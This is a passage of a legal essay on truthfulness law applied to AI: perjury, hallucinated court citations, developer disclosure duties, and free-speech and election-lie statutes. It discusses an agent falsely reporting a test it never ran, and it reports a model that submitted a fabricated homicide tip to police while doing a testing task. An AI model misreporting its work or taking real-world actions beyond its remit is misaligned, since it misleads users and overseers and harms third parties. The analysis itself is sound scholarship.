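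Intent is harder to establish. The agent may have confused a planned test with a completed one, or misread an error message as a success. Written reasoning such as "the test takes too long, so I'll report that it passed" would largely rule out such honest mistakes. Without it, an expert could rerun the task many times, changing one condition at a time. If the agent invented the test mainly when the user demanded proof of one, this would suggest it made the claim to satisfy the user. The reruns would make that explanation of the original report more likely but would not prove it.

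The user can probably prove carelessness without any of this. The company that runs the agent has the log and could use software to check the report against it before the user reads the report. If the report claims a test that isn't in the log, the software could delete the claim or attach a warning. Such a check would cost far less than releasing faulty software, so under Hand's formula the company would struggle to justify leaving it out. The user would still have to show that the company owed her a duty of care and that she lost money by relying on the report, and a contract between them might limit what she could recover.

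To prove fraud, the user would have to show what people at the company knew. If the company's own trials had shown that its agent regularly invented tests, and managers who had read the results kept advertising the agent's reports as reliable, she would have evidence that the managers had lied about the product, whatever the agent itself believed.

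## Oaths, official reports and duties of candour

The law's strictest duties to tell the truth depend on where a person is speaking or what job she does. A man who lies to his neighbour about the colour of a traffic light commits no crime, but he can go to prison for telling the same lie in a witness box. The judge and jury have to decide the case, and often they can only learn what colour the light was from witnesses. People can live with such a strict duty because it covers a small part of their lives and they usually know when it applies.

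An AI system doesn't owe any of these duties itself. When an AI system has written a text, courts look for a person who swore to it, signed it or knowingly sent it. This approach works fairly well for court filings, which somebody always has to sign, but much less well for an AI agent that contacts the police on its own.

### Perjury

Under the general federal perjury statute, a prosecutor has to prove that the accused

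1. took an oath that the law authorised, or signed a statement "under penalty of perjury",
2. made a false statement,
3. on a material matter,
4. without believing it to be true, and
5. wilfully.

Under *Bronston*, a misleading answer that is literally true is not perjury. A false answer given out of confusion or forgetfulness isn't perjury either, because it isn't wilful. The crime exists to protect the court's decision, and a witness who lies is guilty even if no juror believes the lie.

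Federal rules of evidence require every witness to promise to testify truthfully, in a form meant to impress the duty on her conscience. People often exaggerate and simplify in conversation without doing much harm, and a witness needs to know that she must not do so in her testimony. The promise also makes punishment fairer, since she can't later claim that she thought she was speaking casually. The warning matters more than the ceremony, and since 1976 federal law has accepted a signed statement "under penalty of perjury" in place of most sworn statements.

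### Officials, police and lawyers

Section 1001, which covers unsworn lies to the federal government, doesn't require a warning. In 1993 federal agents visited James Brogan, a union official, at home and asked whether he had taken cash or gifts from a company whose workers his union represented. He said no, and the agents told him only afterwards that they had records showing otherwise and that lying to them was a crime. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Brogan v. United States* (1998). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed that the statute covered him, but worried that agents could use it to turn a frightened denial into a felony. Many government forms print a warning anyway, which is fairer and probably more useful, because an agency would usually rather get a true answer than prosecute a false one.

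State laws against false police reports protect officers' time and keep innocent people from coming under suspicion because of a false tip. These laws usually punish only people who know their report is false. The police want to hear from a witness who thinks she may have seen something, and she might not call if an honest mistake could make her a criminal.

Lawyers have a broader duty of candour. Most American states have adopted some version of the American Bar Association's model rule, which forbids a lawyer knowingly to make a false statement of fact or law to a court. She must also correct any material falsehood she has told it, and point out binding decisions that hurt her client if the other side hasn't. If the other side isn't present, she must disclose every material fact, whether or not it helps her client. Judges have too many cases to research each one from scratch, so they depend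 on lawyers in a way they don't depend on ordinary witnesses.

| Duty | What it protects | Warning beforehand | Must the speaker volunteer or correct facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury | Decisions based on sworn evidence | The oath, or the words "under penalty of perjury" | No, though a prompt correction can bar prosecution for court testimony |
| False statements to federal officials | The work of government | Not necessary, but common on forms | Only where another law requires disclosure |
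| False reports to police | Police time and innocent suspects | Usually not necessary | Usually not |
| Lawyer's candour | The court's reliance on lawyers | Professional training and rules | Yes |

### Why an AI system can't commit perjury

The perjury statute applies to "whoever" lies under oath, and in federal law "whoever" covers people and organisations but not software. A model could print the words of an oath, but no court could enforce the oath, because the model has no liberty or money to lose. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the model did not believe its own statement, and researchers' tests for this fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

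Courts long ago solved a similar problem with companies. A company can't swear an oath, so when it answers written questions in a lawsuit, an officer or agent must provide the information available to the company and sign the answers under oath. Courts admit readings from machines such as breathalysers without an oath, and the parties argue about whether the device is reliable. In 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary proposed a rule requiring anyone who offers machine-generated evidence without a supporting expert witness to show that it meets the reliability standard for expert testimony.

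A person who swears to a chatbot's text takes responsibility for it but doesn't necessarily commit perjury if it is wrong. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Jeff Hancock, a Stanford misinformation expert, signed a declaration under penalty of perjury that cited two academic articles GPT-4o had invented. He said he had overlooked the error. The judge accepted that it was unintentional but excluded the whole declaration, stressing that the warning above the signature is supposed to make people check what they sign. German law is stricter and punishes even careless false swearing with up to a year in prison. That rule looks better suited to a time when people can produce a fluent affidavit in seconds, though it might discourage honest witnesses from signing anything.

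### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury, and his lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each real judge named as the author of a fake opinion. He faulted the lawyers for standing by the cases after the court and the airline questioned them, but saw nothing wrong in using AI for research.

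The judge relied on Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil cases, which requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every filing. By presenting it, the signer certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of her knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who trusts her chatbot doesn't knowingly tell the court anything false, so the candour rule doesn't cover her mistake, but Rule 11 still requires her to check. Judges can respond with a fine, an order to pay the other side's costs or a reprimand, but should go no further than necessary to deter others.

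English judges reached much the same position in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court referred lawyers to their regulators and warned that deliberately using fake material could amount to perverting the course of justice, a serious crime.

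These penalties haven't stopped the problem. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker that had recorded AI hallucinations in 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. The list includes some judges' orders. The total doesn't show whether lawyers have become more careless, because far more of them now use AI, and the tracker can include only errors that somebody noticed. Many of the filings come from people without lawyers, who can't be punished by losing a law licence.

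In 933 of the matters, the filing cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. This error is harder to catch than a citation to a nonexistent case, which anyone can discover in a minute, because someone has to read the cited authority.

Specialised research tools reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. Demir cites 2024 tests in which commercial legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries and general-purpose models on at least 58%. Newer models are not reliably better, since GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. In October 2026 a federal court was still dealing with filings whose author had copied claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

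Demir also tested what models do when the right answer isn't available. He took 5,314 passages in which an American court cites an earlier decision, and asked models which of five summaries described the earlier decision. They could also answer "none of these", which was correct for 1,670 passages because he had swapped the true summary for a wrong one. Six language models chose a summary anyway in 38% to 86% of those cases. These were mostly inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may well do better.

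A decision model gives each option a probability instead of writing text. The most cautious one chose a wrong summary in only 30% of those cases, but it answered "none of these" for 26% of the passages that had a correct option. When Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if a decision model chose the same one, wrong citations fell by half. A law firm could use the two models together to decide which cases to read first, but someone would still have to read them.

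The State Bar of California has proposed amending its candour rule to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring whoever signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Careful lawyers already do most of what these proposals would require. The main benefit is probably the specific warning, since a lawyer in a hurry may not realise that "reasonable inquiry" includes checking her chatbot's output.

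### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved homicide. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this and several other incidents in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report at length, Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

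One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips. The model left the name and contact fields blank and wrote that it might have information. It also wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", and placed this person near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September while reviewing old test records and told the police on 7 October, or 8 October by the company's account. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that Anthropic shut the test down the day it found the tip but took nine days to tell the police. Anthropic says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete.

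Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. The tip fits the pretence element almost perfectly, but it is much harder to identify anyone who knew they had no information.

The model is the most obvious candidate, though no prosecutor can charge it. It had not witnessed the killing in Philadelphia, and everything it knew about it came from the page. It would presumably have said so if asked neutrally. But Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The blank contact fields and the nature of the task give this some support, as does a related test described by Novaknown. In that test, Claude was supposed to stop before submitting a form but several times submitted it because it expected another confirmation page. A human tester who typed the same words into a form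 he thought was a dummy would have a good defence. Novaknown replies that a tip box accepts example content and testimony alike. That is true, and it explains why the police were angry, but the crime depends on what the sender knew.

Anthropic's staff knew they were sending an agent to live websites with instructions that allowed it to submit forms. They didn't know about this page or this tip. That looks careless, and perhaps reckless, but the Pennsylvania offence requires knowledge. The theory of collective knowledge doesn't establish it either, because even the combined knowledge of the staff in July didn't include the fact that a false tip was on its way.

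By 28 September, when the tip was more than two months old, somebody at the company knew it was false. A lawyer who discovers that she has misled a court has to correct the error, but the false-report law contains no such duty. This is probably the clearest gap in the law. A murder investigation could go wrong in nine days if detectives took a false tip seriously, and a company that discovers the mistake needs very little time to telephone them.

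The result would be different if somebody had deliberately used an agent to flood the police with false tips, because he would have the guilty knowledge himself and the agent would be his tool. A warning on the form wouldn't supply that knowledge when the tips are accidental. It might lead a well-trained model to stop, but it can't put the company on notice if nobody there reads it.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that technology companies "must take all appropriate steps" to keep their systems from submitting false information. In legal terms, that is a duty of care on whoever runs the agent. Such a duty seems better than stretching a crime that requires knowledge to cover accidents, since a company can block its agents from submitting official forms much more easily than the police can investigate a model's intent.

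### What developers tell the state and the public

California also imposes a duty of truthfulness on the companies that make the most powerful models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A "frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The threshold for catastrophic risk is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

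Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and they may not make false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. Because the ban covers misleading statements, it applies to half-truths that the statute in *Thompson* does not cover. It applies to blog posts and interviews as well as official reports, so a company's spokesperson may be bound by it without the reminder that a witness gets from taking an oath.

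The ban exempts a company's statement only if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances" (quoted in DLA Piper 2025). Honest belief was a sufficient defence for the tramway directors in *Derry v Peek*, but here the belief would also have to be reasonable, which makes the standard close to negligence. Suppose an AI agent tells its developer that it has run a safety test, as in statement D, and the developer repeats this to the state. If the agent's log has no record of the test and nobody checked the log, the developer may have acted in good faith but would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable.

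The ban could discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk at all. The law limits this effect by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and their risk assessments for new models, and to regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. Voluntary remarks could still become rarer, and an executive's frank guess in an interview may be more useful to the public than another polished report. The good-faith exception should protect most such guesses, but companies may still discourage them if their lawyers don't trust the exception.

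The penalties are small. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and only large developers can be penalized. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception during the bill's passage. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the penalty clause covers, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. No executive has to certify the framework personally, as chief executives have had to do with company accounts since 2002, so the law gives no individual a strong reason to check it.

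Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Mayer Brown (2025) lists the types, which include a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Philadelphia tip would almost certainly not qualify, because it deceived nobody at Anthropic and injured no one.

New York's RAISE Act began with a narrower ban than California's law and much larger penalties. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions about the documents it required, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeated violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million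 and $3 million. The amended act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The original knowledge test would have been more lenient towards careless companies than California's reasonableness test, and violations would have been harder to prove in court.

Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself.

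An early dispute under SB 53 concerned the meaning of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. If this kind of defence succeeds, developers will have a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company's claim to have followed an unclear rule is hard to prove false.

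## Free-speech limits and laws against election lies

The First Amendment stops American governments from punishing most speech because of its content, and since 2012 it has clearly protected some deliberate lies. How much it would limit a general duty of truthfulness for AI in the United States depends on which falsehoods the Constitution protects and on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech at all.

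### United States v. Alvarez

According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*, Xavier Alvarez told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, and later pleaded guilty under the Stolen Valor Act but reserved the right to challenge it. Six justices agreed in *United States v. Alvarez* that the Act was unconstitutional, but they gave two different reasons.

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four of the justices. The government had argued that false statements have no value and so deserve no protection, and it could quote earlier decisions that seemed to support this. Kennedy replied that those decisions concerned defamation, fraud or some other "legally cognizable harm", and that falsity alone had never been enough to remove protection. He reasoned that people will inevitably say some false things when they argue freely. If Congress could punish a lie about medals just because it was false,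 he warned, it could do the same for an "endless list of subjects".

He therefore applied the test now usually called strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason for a law and to restrict speech no more than necessary. The government had a good reason to protect the medal's reputation, but it hadn't shown that lies like Alvarez's damaged that reputation. People had ridiculed Alvarez online, and an online database of real recipients would expose most impostors.

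Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, used a more flexible test. He weighed how much the law would harm speech, how important its aims were, how well it would achieve them, and whether a less restrictive law could achieve them too. Breyer thought that false statements about easily checked facts usually deserve less protection than other speech. But some lies are useful, such as those that protect privacy or comfort the sick, and a government that could prosecute any lie might prosecute only its critics. The Act applied even to boasts at a family dinner, and he thought a narrower statute, limited to lies likely to cause specific harm, might survive.

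Justice Samuel Alito and two others dissented, arguing that the First Amendment doesn't protect false statements of fact that do real harm and serve no legitimate interest. Alito noted that even Alvarez's lawyer couldn't name a true statement that the Act might deter. But he would not have let the government punish falsehoods about history, religion or social science, because "it is perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth". All nine justices therefore distrusted the state's judgment on contested subjects, and they disagreed mainly about whether to trust it on plain facts, such as who has a medal.

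Since *Alvarez*, a government can generally punish a lie only if it causes a recognised kind of harm or the speaker tells it for material gain. Fraud laws remain valid because the victim relies on the lie and loses something, or at least because the liar seeks the victim's money. Defamation laws are valid because the lie damages a particular person's reputation. Perjury laws are valid because the lie threatens the judgments of courts, and witnesses know from the oath that they are not speaking casually. In 2013 Congress replaced the Stolen Valor Act. According to Hudson's encyclopaedia entry *United States v. Alvarez*, the new version applies only to people who lie about military service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

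The material-gain limit is not entirely clear because, as Tushnet (2012) pointed out in *U.S. v. Alvarez*, people publish much fully protected speech for profit. A newspaper sells its editorials, and a company may charge $20 a month for all of a chatbot's answers. If any payment were enough, the government could regulate nearly everything a commercial chatbot produces, so courts will probably require a closer connection between the particular lie and the money.

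The four test statements raise little difficulty under this rule, even if a chatbot's output is fully protected speech. Defamation law covers Statement A, the invented conviction. In Statements B and C, a shop and a lender are speaking to their own customers, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. Statement D, the agent's report of a test it never ran, could support an ordinary legal claim if the user lost money by relying on it. The constitutional problem is most serious for falsehoods that cause no such harm, like a wrong answer about history, and for falsehoods about politics.

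### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued the developer, Character Technologies, for wrongful death, among other claims, and the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, on free-speech grounds. Falsehood wasn't the main issue, but both sides set out the free-speech arguments about AI output in detail.

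The developer argues that a chatbot is a new kind of expressive work. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the company compared its chatbots to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected since 2011. The company's motion also stressed that courts have dismissed suits blaming other media for a child's suicide, according to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*. The argument is most convincing where a developer deliberately chose a chatbot's character or opinions. It is weaker for hallucinations, since nobody chose to express them. A company that claims an answer as its own expression will also find it harder to deny, when sued for libel, that the answer is its own statement.

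A second argument for protecting AI output relies on the rights of listeners. The Supreme Court held in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign political propaganda by post without having to request it. The Court didn't need to decide whether the foreign governments sending it had rights. On this view, it doesn't matter that a model has no rights, because its users do. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as a pervasive tool for finding information and creating knowledge. If AI output had no protection, a state could presumably forbid chatbots to criticise the governor.

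Garcia replied that words are speech only if a human means to communicate something by them. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes her main precedent, an appeals court's decision about a talking cat. The judges doubted that the cat had a right to free speech and joked that his owners couldn't assert it for him because he could speak for himself. The company called the precedent misplaced. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, supported Garcia, arguing that a model generates text statistically and has no expressive purpose. The clinic added that copyright law denies protection to work without a human author.

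The comparison with copyright isn't very persuasive. Copyright exists largely to reward authors, so it makes sense to require an author. Free speech also protects readers, and a government that banned a novel whose copyright had expired would still be censoring it. The rest of the no-speaker argument is stronger, but it mainly shows that nobody's conscience is at stake when a regulator restricts a model, and readers could still lose something.

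On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive that output. These positions are hard to reconcile, since users can hardly have a First Amendment right to receive something that isn't speech. She most likely wanted more evidence before deciding. Free-speech advocates criticized the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says she got it wrong. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the point.

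Courts had another chance to decide the question in July 2026, when xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. xAI raised First Amendment claims, but the federal court twice refused to block the law. In its September ruling, quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the court reasoned that a company in real danger of irreparable harm would have sued sooner. The governor had signed the ban in May, and xAI sued five days before it took effect.

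Whether the US Constitution protects AI output therefore remains an open question. The listener's argument seems the strongest of the three, because it explains what the public would lose and doesn't depend on a theory of the machine's mind. But developers may not like that, if the protection exists for users, a rule that makes answers more accurate is easier to defend than one that keeps information from users.

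### How election-lie laws define a lie

Election lies are an especially hard case for laws against falsehood. They can do serious harm because voters can't take back a vote they cast because of a lie. But to enforce such a law, the state has to decide what is true, often within days, while its own officials are competing for power.

Legislators have tried to limit the danger by restricting the subjects these laws cover and the states of mind they punish.

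| Law | What must be false | State of mind | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, candidates | A statement about a candidate in campaign material | Knowledge or recklessness, and a design to affect the result | Struck down in 2016 |
| Minnesota, ballot questions | Paid advertising or campaign material about a ballot question's effect | Knowledge or recklessness | Held unconstitutional in 2014 |
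| Minnesota, voting rules | A material statement, for example about who may vote | Knowledge, and intent to stop somebody voting | Blocked for one group of speakers |
| United Kingdom, section 106 | A statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct | Purpose of affecting the result; honest and reasonable belief is a defence | In force |
| South Australia | A purported fact in an electoral advertisement that is inaccurate and misleading to a material extent | None, with a defence for people who had no part in the content | In force |

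None of these laws fits a chatbot's accidental falsehood well. Suppose a chatbot tells users that the polls close at nine when they close at eight. Minnesota's voting-rules law applies only to a person who knows the statement is false and intends to keep somebody from voting, and a hallucination involves neither that knowledge nor that intent. Section 106 covers only attacks on candidates. South Australia's law doesn't require knowledge, but it applies to electoral advertisements, and an answer to a user's question probably isn't one.

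### Why American courts struck them down

When Congressman Steven Driehaus of Ohio ran for re-election in 2010, an anti-abortion group, the Susan B. Anthony List, accused him of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Whether that was true depended on how one read the Act's insurance subsidies and a presidential order about them. Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission, and a panel found probable cause to believe that the group had broken the law. The group had also planned a billboard, but the billboard's owner refused to display the message after Driehaus's lawyer threatened to sue. Driehaus lost the election and withdrew his complaint, so the commission never decided whether the accusation was false.

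After years of litigation, the Sixth Circuit ruled on the group's own lawsuit in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016). The court accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections. It had upheld similar prohibitions in 1991 on the theory that knowing lies deserve no protection, but it concluded that this theory was no longer valid after *Alvarez*. It then found five faults in Ohio's law.

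- Timing: a final decision might come only after the vote, but an early finding of probable cause could do a candidate's critics serious damage before anyone had proved anything.
- Frivolous complaints: anybody could file one, including a political opponent, and the speaker had to respond before the commission screened it.
- Trivial lies: the law didn't require materiality, so a lie about a candidate's shoe size could be a crime.
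- Intermediaries: it could reach companies that merely carried the message, such as the owner of a billboard.
- Fit: it punished too many harmless statements while missing some harmful ones.

Two of these faults seem easy to repair, since Ohio could have added a materiality requirement and exempted billboard owners. Timing is much harder to fix, because a careful decision takes longer than a campaign and a quick one is likely to be unfair. The commission had to find a violation by clear and convincing evidence before referring a case to prosecutors, but that safeguard applied only after the press had reported the commission's earlier finding.

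Minnesota had modelled its complaint procedure on Ohio's. Two groups opposed to school-funding measures challenged the state's law against false claims about ballot questions, and the Eighth Circuit decided the case, *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*, in 2014. Under the law, anyone could file a complaint within a year. A panel of administrative judges could impose a penalty of up to $5,000, and prosecutors could then bring criminal charges. The groups said they intended to tell the truth but feared having to defend their predictions about school spending before a panel. The lower court had upheld the law even under strict scrutiny. The Eighth Circuit reversed, reasoning that in politics the normal remedy for a false claim is an answer from the other side.

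In August 2026, the Eighth Circuit ruled against a Minnesota law on false statements about voting rules in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026), even though such a law looks easier to defend because the rules are usually certain and the state knows them best. The law forbids spreading information within 60 days of an election if the speaker knows it is materially false and intends to stop somebody from voting. Another Minnesota statute lets people with felony convictions vote once they leave prison. The Alliance believes that this second statute violates the state constitution, which restores the vote only to people who have regained their civil rights, and it wanted to tell the public that felons still serving their sentences can't vote.

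The Minnesota Attorney General's *Ellison Brief* (2023) argued that the Alliance had nothing to fear because it believed what it was saying, and so wasn't knowingly saying anything false. But Anoka County had already filed a claim against the Alliance seeking damages and an injunction. The honest-belief defence protects a speaker less if officials can sue first and argue about her beliefs later.

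The judges held that the state couldn't treat the Alliance's claim as unprotected speech. Fraud law requires a listener who acted on the lie, but this statute required only the speaker's intent. There was also no long tradition of punishing lies about voting. The statute also failed strict scrutiny. Minnesota could have told felons under supervision their rights, since it had all their names and contact details. The law covered only lies that discourage voters, so the Alliance could legally have advertised that 16-year-olds may vote. The most serious flaw was that a court could forbid speech in advance on a "reasonable basis" for expecting a violation, and the order might last until after the election.

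The result seems right for a group arguing about what a constitution means. The reasoning is less convincing for a campaign that texts voters a false election date the night before the election, because the state may have no list of the recipients and no time to reach them. In 2018 the Supreme Court remarked that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The Eighth Circuit read this to mean only that such a law is possible if it passes the usual tests. Its order protects the Alliance and its members, and the court didn't decide whether Minnesota could punish a lie about the election date.

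### Britain and South Australia

Section 106 of the UK's Representation of the People Act 1983 forbids false statements of fact about a candidate's "personal character or conduct", made to affect the election result, unless the speaker reasonably believed them. In the 2010 general election Phil Woolas, a Labour minister, kept his seat in Oldham East and Saddleworth by 103 votes. His leaflets had suggested that his Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, was courting Muslim extremists who advocated violence. Watkins petitioned a special election court, where two judges found beyond reasonable doubt that Woolas had made false statements without believing them. They declared the election void. Woolas lost his seat and could not stand again for three years, and Labour won the new election.

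On review, the High Court set aside one finding, about a claim that Watkins had broken a promise to live in the constituency, because the claim concerned his political rather than personal conduct. This distinction keeps judges out of policy arguments, but it is hard to apply because a politician's honesty is part of their politics. It also leaves candidates free to lie about taxes or hospitals, which may matter more to voters. Section 106 would probably not have covered the accusation against Driehaus, because it concerned his vote in Congress.

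South Australia's Electoral Act goes further, covering policy claims as well as personal ones, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the advertiser knew the advertisement was misleading. The electoral commissioner can ask an advertiser to withdraw a misleading advertisement and publish a retraction, and can go to the state's Supreme Court if the advertiser refuses. The maximum fine is A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for an organisation. In 1995 the state's courts upheld the law against a challenge based on the freedom of political communication that Australian judges find implied in the constitution.

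The British and South Australian laws suggest that a democracy can punish some election lies for decades without adopting general censorship. They don't prove that the American courts were wrong. Britain's law covers only certain subjects and lets judges decide after the vote, which sometimes means removing an elected member. South Australia's law applies during the campaign, but it covers only advertisements and relies mainly on retractions. Ohio's law covered almost every statement about a candidate, let anyone complain and threatened speakers with up to six months in prison. Both foreign laws also depend on parties accepting that the people who rule on complaints are impartial, and a country where parties don't accept this would have trouble copying them.

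### Deepfake election laws

Laws against deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people, seem to avoid disputes about what is true. A court may struggle to decide whether a health law funds abortion, but it can usually find out whether a politician said the words in a recording. The main difficulty is satire, because a satirist can use a fake voice without claiming that anything really happened.

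In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who publishes political parodies, posted a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody. Elon Musk shared it without the label, and California's governor then signed two laws against election deepfakes. One of them, AB 2839, allowed satire only with a disclaimer and let any recipient of "materially deceptive" election content sue the person who posted it.

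In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), federal judge John Mendez struck that law down. He accepted that deepfakes are a real threat to elections, citing robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote. But the law covered content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects, whereas defamation law protects reputations and fraud law requires reliance and injury. It also punished only fakes that hurt a candidate or undermined confidence in an election, so a fake that flattered a candidate was legal. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by Kohls's lawyers, Mendez thought the required disclaimer would "kill the joke" and found the law too vague, partly because California couldn't say whether Kohls's own video broke it.

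Mendez suggested narrower laws that would punish fakes that actually interfere with voting, punish false statements about when, where and how to vote, or let only the injured candidate sue. He also thought California hadn't shown why fact-checking would fail. The state's expert testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter. The other side's expert pointed to Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, and to the chatbot Grok. Grok is a questionable example, because the following month a Hamburg court ordered its maker to stop it from repeating a false claim about a campaign group. Community Notes is better evidence, but its corrections don't help much if they arrive after the polls close.

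The other California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez had ruled against it earlier in August. He based his ruling on Section 230 and gave no opinion on the free-speech arguments, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. California appealed in September 2025. The opponents' lawyers say their March 2026 brief defends the ruling on AB 2655. The Ninth Circuit had apparently not decided the appeal by early December.

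Minnesota's deepfake law is still in force, largely because courts haven't ruled on its merits. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake shortly before an election without the subject's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A person who didn't know the item was a deepfake can still be guilty if they reasonably should have known, which is a lower standard than Ohio's. A candidate who breaks the law forfeits the office.

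Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Musk's unlabelled post. This is the lawsuit in which the state's misinformation expert cited articles in a sworn statement that GPT-4o had invented. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces the Eighth Circuit's decision of 9 February. The judges held that Kohls couldn't sue because the law doesn't cover labelled parodies, which a reasonable viewer doesn't take for real recordings. Franson could sue, but she had waited 16 months to challenge a law she had voted for, and the judges refused to block it while the case continued.

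X Corp., which owns the platform X, brought a separate case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, in 2025. The trial court paused the company's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino denied X Corp.'s request for an early ruling because the company hadn't shown that the law could harm it (court docket at Law360, *X Corp. v. Ellison*). According to FindLaw, she thought users who post deepfakes might be charged but X Corp. probably wouldn't be. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) reports that, as of August 2026, the Kohls case was waiting for possible coordination with X Corp.'s case.

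Before the 2026 midterm elections, a speaker could share an unlabelled deepfake in California but risked prosecution for doing so in Minnesota. Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states.

### A truth regulator for AI

Anyone who wants the state to police the truthfulness of AI has to explain why this would work better than the Ohio Elections Commission's policing of election lies. There are some good reasons to think it might.

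The American courts relied heavily on counter-speech, which works badly against false statements by chatbots. Driehaus could read the press release about him and answer it. If a chatbot tells 50,000 voters in private conversations that a candidate has withdrawn, the candidate may never find out, and each voter may see slightly different words. A regulator could also avoid the problem of timing by testing a model months before an election with thousands of questions about polling hours and registration deadlines. It could then have the provider fix the errors while nobody is under accusation. The fear that silences human speakers is also largely absent. An activist facing prison may stop saying what she believes, but a model has no convictions to suppress, and a provider can correct a polling date without giving up an opinion.

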